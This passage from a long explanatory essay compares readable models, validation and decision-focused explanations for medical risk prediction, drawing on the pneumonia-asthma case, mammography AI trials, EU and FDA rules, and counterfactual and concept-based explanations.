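The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of disease. A risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of about −2.2. The baseline $\beta_0$ is the value for an average patient, and each $f$ is the curve for one input. Ordinary logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. To get a prediction, the computer or the doctor reads one number off each curve and adds them to the baseline.

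Suppose the clinic used an additive model for the invented patient:

| Term | Contribution | Running total | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.2 | −2.2 | 10% |
| Fasting glucose | +1.5 | −0.7 | 33% |
| BMI | +0.5 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Age | +0.28 | 0.08 | 52% |

These four numbers are the whole calculation, so the doctor can work out by hand how a different test result would change the prediction. If a repeat test gave an average glucose result, glucose would contribute 0, the total would be −1.42, and her risk would be about 19%, just under the clinic's threshold of 20%. The SHAP shares for the more complex model in the earlier example can't be used this way. Subtracting glucose's 26 points from 52% leaves 26%, but that model's average prediction from her BMI and age alone was 20%.

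For an additive model this simple, there is no difference between a term and an attribution in log-odds. SHAP would return the same +1.5, +0.5 and +0.28.

Few people think in log-odds. The +0.5 for BMI would raise an average patient's risk from 10% to 15%, but it raises this patient's from 40% to 52%, given her glucose and age. A doctor therefore has no single figure to give her for how many percentage points come from her weight.

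Developers can add terms for pairs of inputs when a plain GAM misses their combined effects. Each term gives one number for every combination of, say, age and BMI, which a doctor can read from a coloured grid.

### Concept bottleneck models and prototype networks

Points and curves do not suit images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Two designs keep a neural network but make its last steps readable.

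A concept bottleneck model first estimates whether features clinicians have names for are present, then computes the diagnosis from those estimates alone. Suppose a model scores a mole 0.9 for an irregular border and 0.7 for several colours, and its last step uses weights of 2 and 1.5 and a constant of −2. The total is 2 × 0.9 + 1.5 × 0.7 − 2 = 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% risk of melanoma. A dermatologist who sees only one colour can change the 0.7 to 0, and the risk falls to 45%. The dermatologist still cannot see how the network arrived at 0.9 for the border.

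A prototype network classifies a new image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. During training, it picks out small patches typical of each class. It then measures how closely parts of the new image resemble each patch, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds up the results for each class. Rudin shows a network that identifies a clay-colored sparrow because its head, throat, feathers and abdomen resemble stored patches from other clay-colored sparrows. The network actually used these patches to classify the bird, but they don't show which quality, such as colour or texture, made two patches similar.

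### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The best-known medical example for this view comes from a large mid-1990s research project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project chose logistic regression anyway.

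One of the other methods produced plain rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. But a hospital that used the rule to decide on admission would have turned away patients who were surviving because of intensive care.

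The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. It knew several ways to correct that, such as retraining without asthma patients, but it could not find out which other patterns of this kind the networks contained. Logistic regression also gave asthma a weight with the wrong sign, but anyone could see that weight and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pairwise interactions on 9,847 patients from the same project and tested it on another 4,352. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original team had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these conditions also do better because they get earlier and more aggressive care. An expert can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero, or by redrawing it so that asthma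 raises the risk, without changing the other 55 terms.

This case is a strong argument for inspecting a model before using it on patients. It is a weaker argument against black boxes, because SHAP would probably have shown that asthma lowered the neural network's predictions too, much as it exposed Prescience's dependence on the hospital. The readable model has a clearer advantage when the error needs to be fixed, because a neural network doesn't store the effect of asthma in a single number that can be changed.

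However, the expert who repairs the model by redrawing the term has to guess how many asthma patients would have died without intensive care, because the data don't show it. Testing can't settle the matter either, because a model scores better on the test data if it has the asthma pattern, as Caruana (2022) pointed out in the talk *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. The unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, which needs to know how patients fare under usual care, but not a doctor deciding on treatment.

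### Accuracy on tables of patient data

In Caruana's comparison, the additive model was about as accurate as boosted trees, a black-box method similar to XGBoost. On the pneumonia data, the additive model with pairwise interactions had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. On a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the additive model and boosted trees both reached about 0.78, and logistic regression reached 0.75.

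Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, reviewed 71 studies from across medicine that compared logistic regression with machine learning on patient data. The studies were published between January 2016 and August 2017 and contained 282 comparisons. The reviewers rated a comparison as low risk of bias only if it passed five checks, including that both methods had the same predictors and that the testing was sound.

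In the 145 comparisons of machine learning with logistic regression at low risk of bias, the average difference in AUROC was 0.00 on the logit scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18. This scale stretches AUROC values near 1, so a gain there counts for more than an equal gain near 0.5. In the 137 comparisons at high risk of bias, machine learning was ahead by 0.34. If logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.75, a lead of 0.34 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.81 for machine learning, while the interval for the comparisons at low risk of bias runs from about 0.71 to 0.78. Much of the apparent advantage of machine learning therefore came from comparisons at high risk of bias.

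The review has limits as evidence for Rudin's view. Its machine-learning group includes single decision trees, which did worse than the other methods and pull the average down. The median study also had only 1,250 patients, which makes it hard for flexible methods to show an advantage. And 79% of the studies didn't address calibration.

Later reviews of single conditions have found similar results. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025), on stroke treatment, found a mean AUROC of 0.83 for regression models and 0.81 for machine learning, but the machine-learning results ranged from 0.65 to 0.98. These averages come from different studies with different patients, so they are weak evidence of which method would perform better on the same data.

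Direct comparisons with newer methods are less favourable to logistic regression. Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*, tested ten models on eight datasets from one Chinese hospital. Among the best were CatBoost, which builds boosted trees, and TabPFN, a neural network that its developers trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. Four of the datasets show the range of results:

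| Task | Patients | AUROC, logistic regression | AUROC, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke of unknown cause, from heart ultrasound | 310 | 0.785 | 0.786 |
| Adenomyosis (a disease of the womb), from blood tests | 1,192 | 0.887 | 0.901 |
| Stroke of unknown cause, from laboratory tests | 289 | 0.831 | 0.887 |
| Deep vein thrombosis in intensive care | 789 | 0.693 | 0.777 |

The gap in the last row is large enough that a hospital insisting on logistic regression would probably miss patients.

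Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, compared models on twelve clinical tasks with between 788 and 139,528 patients. On every task, the best model other than TabPFN was boosted trees or a random forest (an average of many trees), rather than logistic regression. Linear models also do badly outside medicine. In *TabAbax* (2026), which compares methods for tabular data, the best linear entry had a win rate of 29%, compared with 56% for CatBoost.

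This evidence counts against plain logistic regression, but Rudin's claim covers every readable model, and neither Wu nor Shaktah included an additive model. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on small tabular datasets but weaker where many inputs interact. For example, an additive model limited to pairwise interactions would miss a risk that arises only in older patients with poor kidney function who take a particular drug, because that risk depends on three factors together.

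Developers who want a readable model have to try several methods. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen of them on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes, which include most diagnoses, no method was reliably best, and the characteristics of a dataset didn't predict which would perform best. The sparser models also took much longer to train.

Rudin gives a reason to expect that the search for a readable model will often succeed. Many different models usually fit a limited set of patients almost equally well. Rudin calls this collection of models the Rashomon set and argues that if it is large, it probably contains a readable one. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee a readable model for any particular disease, and developers can only find out whether one exists by looking for it.

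Rudin proposes two regulations. One would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The evidence supports the milder proposal better, because the performance lost by using a readable model varies from almost nothing to nearly a tenth of the AUROC scale, and a hospital can't weigh that loss unless somebody has measured it.

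### Accuracy on images

Rudin accepts that deep neural networks brought major gains in computer vision. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (2025), a viewpoint article, finds that neither method is consistently better on tables of patient data but describes machine learning as clearly superior for medical images and text. A readable model for images therefore has to keep most of the neural network.

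According to Rudin, prototype networks have been about as accurate as the networks they came from. Her example is bird identification, where the parts to compare, such as heads and wings, are easy to point to. Early disease on a chest X-ray may be a faint change across a whole lung, with no distinct part to compare. The bird results show that the design can work, but not how much accuracy it would lose in radiology.

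Concept bottleneck models require experts to label the training images for every concept, and a strict bottleneck discards any useful sign in the pixels that the concepts don't cover. Developers can let extra information bypass the concepts, but then the readable sum no longer describes the whole model.

Rudin also describes a chest X-ray network that picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of X-ray machine, not the state of the lungs. Rudin believes an interpretable model would have revealed this, but grants that a post-hoc explanation would have too. For images, then, the case for readable models rests more on the risk that heatmaps mislead than on proof that readable models are equally accurate.

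### How readable models can mislead

A readable term accurately describes how the model uses an input, but it can still be misleading about patients. Anyone who read the pneumonia model's asthma graph as medical knowledge would conclude that asthma protects people. A term also depends on which other inputs the model has. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) discusses the asthma case and suggests that adding one input closely correlated with asthma would probably reverse the sign of the asthma term.

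Rudin's argument that many models can be equally good raises a related problem, because a small change in the data can produce a different model that is just as accurate. For the invented patient, one hospital's model might add 0.5 for BMI while another's adds 0.25 for BMI and 0.25 for waist size, and both would predict 52%. Rudin sees this as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. But if experts choose a model because it matches their expectations, it is poor evidence that those expectations are right.

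A doctor who saw only the graph might take all three changes in the pneumonia model's age curve for medical facts. The risk jumps at 67 and again at 86, and falls above 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. They attribute the fall to overfitting, because the data contain very few people that old.

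Size also limits how readable a model is. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. The hospital readmission model had 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed the six largest terms for each of three patients rather than trying to examine the whole model. For one patient, whose predicted risk was 93%, four of the six terms were counts of earlier hospital stays.

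They estimate that often fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient, still far more than a doctor can take in. A list of the top six terms gives exact numbers but, like a short SHAP list, leaves out most of the calculation. A dangerous term like the one for asthma could go unnoticed among the thousands that nobody reads. The invented patient's clinic uses a dozen check-up measurements, so its staff could read every curve in the model before using it.

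## The view that validation matters more than explanation

Staff at the invented patient's clinic could read every curve in a small additive model and still not know whether its 52% figure is right. Supporters of validation would first test the model's predictions on similar patients, which they think protects patients better than a readable formula or an added explanation.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor about a single prediction, and they recommend thorough validation instead. The philosopher Alex John London had argued in 2019 that accuracy should come before explanation in medicine, where few of the underlying mechanisms are understood. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial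 Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question. They identified London as the figurehead of those who put accuracy first, and found no consensus and no trend over the six years covered.

### The comparison with drugs

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it relieves pain. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and how it works is still uncertain. Patients would not have benefited from waiting until the mechanisms were known.

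A persuasive theory can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that they were wrong.

Applied to disease-prediction models, the argument runs in four steps:

1. A model is worth using if it leads to better decisions than the alternatives.
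2. Careful testing on patients measures this directly.
3. An explanation is much weaker evidence, because a convincing one can accompany a wrong prediction.
4. If the most accurate model is a black box, a hospital that rejects it for a more understandable one will miss some cases of disease.

London concludes that hospitals should require good test results and use each model only for the task on which it passed.

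Blackman and Veerapen support the fourth step with a mathematical point. Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model can equal the best model overall but never beat it. This is true but has little bearing on real projects, because developers work with limited data and never find the best possible model. Restricting a model's form can even help by preventing overfitting, as it may have done on the pneumonia data. The fourth step also gives no reason to reject post-hoc explanations, which leave the model and its accuracy unchanged, so the argument against those depends on the third step.

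The comparison with drugs is least convincing when a model is used in a new place. A drug's chemistry is the same in every hospital, but a model's performance depends on local equipment, patients and record-keeping. Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen point out that a model can do badly in another hospital in the same city. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand left many of the images ungradable.

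Another critic notes that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about the patient went into the decision, and can hesitate if the trials included few people of the patient's age or ethnicity. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can make the same check on a black box by comparing the patient with the people in its training data. But this check works only if the developer publishes who those people were, and it covers only recorded characteristics.

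### What an explanation can show about one prediction

Ghassemi and colleagues distinguish explaining a prediction from justifying it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) summarises their point that showing how a model arrived at an output doesn't show that a doctor ought to accept it. This would hold even if the explanation were perfectly faithful to the model.

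Suppose the clinic looks up 200 earlier patients whose predicted risks were close to 52%. If 104 of them turned out to have diabetes, 52% is about right for patients like her. If only 60 did, the real risk is closer to 30%. Her SHAP shares would be the same in both cases, so the doctor can't use them to tell which case applies.

Results from the 200 earlier patients show how often the model is right across a group, but not whether this patient is an exception. Suppose that last month she started taking steroid tablets, which can raise blood glucose, and that few of the 200 were taking them. An explanation that lists glucose first might prompt her doctor to think of the steroids. The doctor might notice the high glucose result in her record anyway, but when a model uses hundreds of inputs, a short list of those that most affected the prediction makes this easier.

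Explanations may also lead people to misplace their trust. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an article about Ghassemi's research, reports that people can find explainable AI more trustworthy even when it is less accurate.

### Error detection, appeals, responsibility and consent

Defenders of explanation give four main reasons why good test results aren't enough. The first is that a doctor who sees the model's reasons can catch its mistakes. Blackman and Veerapen reply that clinicians, even with explanations, "struggle to consistently distinguish between accurate and inaccurate AI predictions". Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which heatmaps did help radiologists tell the two apart (a later section weighs such experiments). They also argue that an inexact explanation, like a simplified scientific model, can be useful if it helps a doctor predict how the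 output would change with different inputs.

The second reason is that a patient can't easily challenge a decision if nobody can say what it was based on, and a doctor who disagrees with a black box has no reasoning to respond to. Blackman and Veerapen think this objection confuses a black box with a system that decides alone. If a doctor makes the decision and uses the model as one source among several, the patient can question the doctor.

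That reply works well when the doctor has other grounds for a decision. The invented patient's doctor can point to her glucose result and order a cheap blood test to settle any disagreement with the model. The reply works less well when the decision rests on the score alone, as it would if a hospital used a black-box model to rank patients for a scarce intensive-care bed. A patient near the bottom of the list could learn how accurate the model was on average, but not whether it had used a wrong fact about them.

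The third reason is responsibility. Some publications in the review argue that doctors can't answer for a decision without knowing the grounds for the advice, and may follow the model simply to avoid blame. Blackman and Veerapen reply that good decisions can have bad outcomes, so after an injury a doctor should be judged on whether their process was reasonable. They compare black boxes to clinical guidelines, which doctors consult but don't have to follow, even though about half of the guidelines' recommendations rest on expert opinion alone.

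The comparison with guidelines is only partly apt. A guideline normally states which patients a recommendation covers, so a doctor can see when a patient falls outside it. A black-box model has no such statement unless its developer adds one. Blackman and Veerapen themselves reject the more common comparison with MRI scanners, because the radiologists who interpret the scans understand the physics.

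The last reason is consent, since some publications argue that patients can't agree to a procedure unless somebody can explain the advice behind it. Blackman and Veerapen answer that consent has never required an account of mechanisms, only of benefits and risks. They add that, by some estimates, up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms, and doctors treat them anyway. To consent to a blood test, the invented patient needs to know what the test involves and how likely it is to find diabetes. A calibrated 52% gives her that likelihood. She can't learn from it how to lower her risk, but she doesn't need to know that to agree to the test.

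Blackman and Veerapen conclude that the arguments published so far don't show that explanations are necessary when a clinician takes part in the decision, though they find the case against fully autonomous black boxes compelling. Hatherley and colleagues defend only the weaker claim that explanations are one useful tool, to be combined with information about who built the system, how reliable it is and where it is known to fail. Explanations can be useful without being necessary, so the two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest.

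### What validation involves

A model can fail in a new setting, so one good test isn't enough. The first stage of validation is testing it on external data. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, researchers ran an AI system on 249,402 past breast screenings from Southern Denmark, which included 2,033 cancers. They set its threshold so that it raised about as many false alarms as the first radiologist to read each image.

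| Cancers found | First radiologist | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the screening programme had detected | 1,252 | 1,156 |
| Cancers that appeared later, between screenings | 39 | 117 |
| Total | 1,291 | 1,273 |

The totals are nearly equal, but the AI and the radiologists missed different cancers, which is a reason to expect the two together to do better than either alone. An overall accuracy figure would not have shown this difference. The comparison slightly favours the radiologists, because the first row consists of cancers that radiologists had already found.

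The second stage is to check subgroups, since a model can be accurate on average but poor for some patients. This takes a lot of data. If 1,000 people take part in a test of the diabetes model, 100 have the disease and 5% of those belong to a particular ethnic group, the model's sensitivity for that group would be estimated from only five people. One missed case would change the estimate by 20 percentage points.

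A prospective trial comes next, in which doctors use the model on new patients and researchers compare the results with usual care. Accuracy on past records doesn't guarantee better decisions, as the ORACLE trial showed in anaesthesia. The trial also has to match the model's intended use. The pneumonia models predicted deaths under usual care, which doesn't show whom a hospital can safely send home.

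Monitoring continues after a hospital adopts the model. If the clinic's laboratory changed its glucose test and results came out 5% higher, predicted risks would rise even though the patients were no sicker. The clinic could notice this by rechecking calibration among the patients it flags. But it sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 20% without a blood test, so it wouldn't see the cases the model misses unless it also tested a random sample of those patients. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* studies performance in routine use on a larger scale, in Germany.

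### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that testing can establish a model's value comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. The detection rates in the first row of the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel.

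| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The team set out to show that AI would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its aim but did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant.

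AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared as interval cancers during the follow-up. Some would probably have been found at a later screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier, and others might never have caused harm. The expert panel leans towards a real benefit because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

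In the study by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the software showed radiologists a risk score from 1 to 10 for every examination in the AI group. For scores of 8 to 10, about 30% of examinations, it could also mark suspicious spots on the image and score each one. The radiologists read the image first without the marks and then with them. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The team told the radiologists to recall women in the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the other group, two radiologists read every image without AI.

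Besides the score, the radiologists saw marks showing where to look, as a heatmap does, but no explanation of why a spot was suspicious or how the software reached its score. According to Imaging Technology News (2025), the team wanted the scores and marks to create a "beneficial bias", making readers more alert on high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. No group saw the scores without the marks, so the trial can't show how much the marks contributed. It does show that a neural network can improve screening even when radiologists get no explanation of its reasoning.

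AI also reduced the number of readings radiologists made by 44%. In an interim analysis of 80,020 women, they made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the group without AI. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that among women with extremely dense breasts, whose images are harder to read, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without.

On this view, the next hospital would still need to validate the software itself. All the readings took place at one centre, where 16 radiologists used images from one manufacturer's scanners, and the team didn't record race or ethnicity. The trial also tested only version 1.7.0, and software, unlike a drug, can change after its trial. Recruitment began in April 2021, and the developer may well have replaced that version by the time the final results appeared in January 2026.

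### Other trials of AI-assisted diagnosis

Evidence from outside breast screening is weaker. *Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026), a meta-analysis in *Applied Sciences*, pooled five randomised trials with 12,657 participants. It found a standardised mean difference of 0.18 between results with and without AI support. This measure divides the difference between two groups by the spread of results within them, and 0.18 means roughly that a typical result with AI would beat 57% of the results without it.

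The confidence interval ran from 0.003 to 0.362, so the true gain could be close to nothing. When the reviewers left out the trial with the largest effect, the estimate fell to 0.14 and was no longer statistically significant. They also calculated a range of −0.24 to 0.60 for the effect in a new setting, so a hospital that adopted such a system could see diagnoses get slightly worse.

Even this modest result is uncertain, because the paper has internal inconsistencies. The text describes the largest trial as a study of chest X-rays, but the trial's title in the reference list concerns bleeding in the brain. The paper gives an average effect of 0.38 for four of the trials and 0.02 for the fifth, but the fifth had only 58 participants and could hardly pull the overall average down to 0.18. The large total number of participants is also less impressive because most were patients, and the question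 is how well doctors diagnose.

The evidence for the whole view has a larger gap. Diagnostic Imaging reports on a separate meta-analysis of 49 randomised trials of AI in radiology, none of which measured patients' health outcomes. Modern drugs usually had to show some benefit to patients in trials before they were licensed. Supporters of validation who rely on the comparison with drugs should expect the same of diagnostic models, and few models have met that standard.

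### What the law asks for

Some defenders of explanation argue that the law already requires it. In Europe they often cite the General Data Protection Regulation, but Blackman and Veerapen note that its clearest mention of a right to an explanation is in a recital, a part of the text that isn't binding.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more specific. It treats most diagnostic software as high-risk, and three of its articles bear on the dispute:

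- Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. They must cover features that help to explain its output where it has them.
- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output.
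- Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. It applies to a list of uses that includes emergency triage, but not to ordinary diagnostic devices, which the Act classes as high-risk by another route.

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act require much of what supporters of validation want, such as published accuracy and known limits, but they don't prescribe SHAP, heatmaps or any other method. A doctor might still struggle to "interpret" the output of a black box that gives only a number, so the wording is open to dispute.

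The Act originally scheduled Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026, and Articles 13 and 14 to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the second date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the duties for diagnostic devices had not taken effect by December 2026.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and is not binding.

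To qualify, software must meet four criteria. According to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), one excludes programs that analyse medical images, so the Swedish mammography software could not qualify. Another concerns explanation. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the software must let the clinician "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that the clinician doesn't rely primarily on them. The diabetes model at the invented patient's clinic uses ordinary check-up results and might meet both criteria.

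The FDA has relaxed what it expects clinicians to see. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, an insurer's commentary, explains that the 2022 version expected a detailed description of the inputs and the algorithm's logic, which is hard to provide for machine learning. The new version accepts a description of the developer's general approach. A National Law Review commentary adds that the software should present relevant patient information, including what is unknown. For the invented patient, that could mean showing her glucose, BMI and age and noting that nobody had recorded her medication.

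According to another commentary in the National Law Review, the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. A clinician with seconds to act can't review much, however good the explanation. A developer whose black box fails the test can still sell it as a medical device, but may then have to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective. American law therefore treats evidence given to regulators partly as an alternative to letting clinicians review the basis for the advice, and calls for more testing where they have less chance to check it.

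## The view that explanations should be designed around the decision

Even when a model is well tested, the invented patient's doctor must decide whether to believe the 52% and whether anything would change the plan to test her. Supporters of the fourth view think explanations can help with this, but that many fail because they suit the engineer who built the model. SHAP shares of 26, 11 and 5 points show which inputs moved the output, which is what an engineer wants to know, but a doctor wants to know whether this is one of the patients the model gets wrong.

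On this view, explanations should help doctors rely on a system appropriately, and higher trust is welcome only when it serves that aim. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, call the usual design "oracular" because the system gives a single answer, often with a persuasive explanation. They argue that developers should treat an explanation as part of how a doctor and a system work together, and should pay attention to the behaviour it produces. An explanation that made a doctor doubt a wrong prediction would then count as a success even if it lowered their trust.

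### Counterfactual explanations

For the invented patient, a counterfactual explanation could read: "With a normal glucose result, the model would return 18%." That is below the clinic's 20% threshold, so her doctor can see that the advice to test her depends on a single laboratory value. If she ate breakfast before the blood test, the doctor can repeat it before acting on the advice. The SHAP shares also rank glucose highest, but they don't show whether a different result would have changed the advice.

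Software finds a counterfactual by searching for the altered patient $x'$ who is closest to the real patient $x$ but falls on the other side of the threshold:

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')<0.20$$

Here $f$ is the model and $d$ is the distance between the two patients. A common choice is to add up the changes, after dividing each by how much that measurement usually varies from person to person. Otherwise a change of 2 units in BMI would count the same as a change of 2 units in glucose, which is medically much larger. Suppose the search tries four changes to her record:

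| Change | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Normal glucose | 18% |
| Healthy BMI | 33% |
| Age 35 instead of 55 | 43% |
| Healthy BMI, and glucose only slightly raised | 19% |

Either normal glucose or the combination in the last row brings her below the threshold. Which is closer to her current values depends on how the developer measures distance, so two programs could give her doctor different counterfactuals for the same prediction. According to *LLM-based feature selection and counterfactual explanations*, a paper on schizophrenia, researchers have since proposed methods that show several varied counterfactuals, allow only changes a person could make, or are consistent with known causes and effects.

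The 18%, like the rerun with a healthy BMI, describes the model and is not medical advice. A drug that lowered her glucose before the check-up might only hide the diabetes that the clinic is looking for. Advice makes more sense when a model predicts future disease. *A novel method to derive personalized minimum viable recommendations* uses counterfactuals to work out small personal changes that could help prevent type 2 diabetes. Such advice is sound only if the inputs to be changed are causes of the disease.

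Counterfactuals may be especially useful for images, because a heatmap shows which region mattered but not which of its features mattered. Pneumonia appears on an X-ray as cloudiness in the lungs, a difference in texture more than position. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained a pair of neural networks, one to turn an X-ray with pneumonia into a healthy-looking one and the other to do the reverse. Training penalised any change left in an image after both conversions, which kept the ribs and heart in place.

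The team also added a penalty for altered images that failed to change the classifier's answer, because an image that looks healthy to a person cannot be used to explain a classifier that still reports pneumonia. With this penalty, 95% of the altered images changed the classifier's answer, compared with 38% without it. The method worked almost every time on healthy X-rays but on 87% of those that showed pneumonia.

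In an online experiment that followed, 118 people each saw one kind of explanation: counterfactual images, LIME, or heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a prediction back through the network to the pixels. Participants had to predict whether the classifier would report pneumonia on each of 12 X-rays. The counterfactual group did much better than either of the others, by about one and a half standard deviations, and was more satisfied with its explanations. It also reported more trust than the LRP group, but the difference in trust between it and the LIME group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

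In their systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) call this the strongest evidence for example-based explanations, which they take to include counterfactuals. They state that counterfactuals beat both heatmap methods on trust, but the LIME result doesn't support this. They also count all 118 participants as clinicians, although they acknowledge elsewhere that the participants were not experts, and only eight had any experience in health care.

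The experiment is good evidence that counterfactual images help laypeople understand what a classifier does. It can't show that doctors would diagnose better with them, because it didn't measure diagnoses. The trust result is also hard to count as a benefit, because the team deliberately chose X-rays so that the classifier was wrong on half of them.

### Explanations in a dermatologist's own terms

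A concept-based explanation lists the signs of melanoma that the model found and may mark where they are, so a dermatologist can examine the lesion and agree or disagree. Concept bottleneck models produce these explanations as part of computing their predictions.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system of this type to tell melanomas from ordinary moles, with explanations that closely matched those dermatologists gave. In a three-phase study, dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and had more trust in the system than when they used conventional AI. The team also assessed accuracy, but the advantages it reports for explanations are in confidence and trust.

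A second study focused on diagnostic accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The dermatologists saw each image first with only the AI's diagnosis and later with an explanation as well. With explanations, their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or roughly one more correct image for every two dermatologists. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

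The average gain was statistically significant, but the dermatologists always saw every image without explanations first, so a second look could account for some or all of the improvement. Among the 25 dermatologists tested with a dedicated eye tracker instead of a webcam, the gain was 2.3 points and not significant.

The eye tracker counted fixations, which are pauses in gaze that lasted about 0.3 seconds on average. The figures below are averages per image.

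| | Dermatologist agreed with the AI | Dermatologist disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists looked harder at images when they disagreed with the AI, as supporters of this view would want, but they did so almost as much without an explanation (5.4 extra fixations) as with one (6.0). Showing an explanation added only two or three fixations per image, less than a second of looking. This doesn't prove that they ignored the explanations, because they may have spent less time on the mole itself the second time.

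Using concepts seems to have had little effect on the system's accuracy. On images from outside its development data, Chanda and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 76.9%, compared with 77.1% for a standard neural network.

### Uncertainty, and how much detail to show

A doctor deciding how far to rely on a prediction also needs to know how uncertain the prediction is. Suppose the model gave the invented patient a range of 41% to 63% around her 52%. The doctor would still plan to test her even at 41%. For a patient at 22%, a range of 12% to 35% would give the doctor good reason to put more weight on family history or symptoms.

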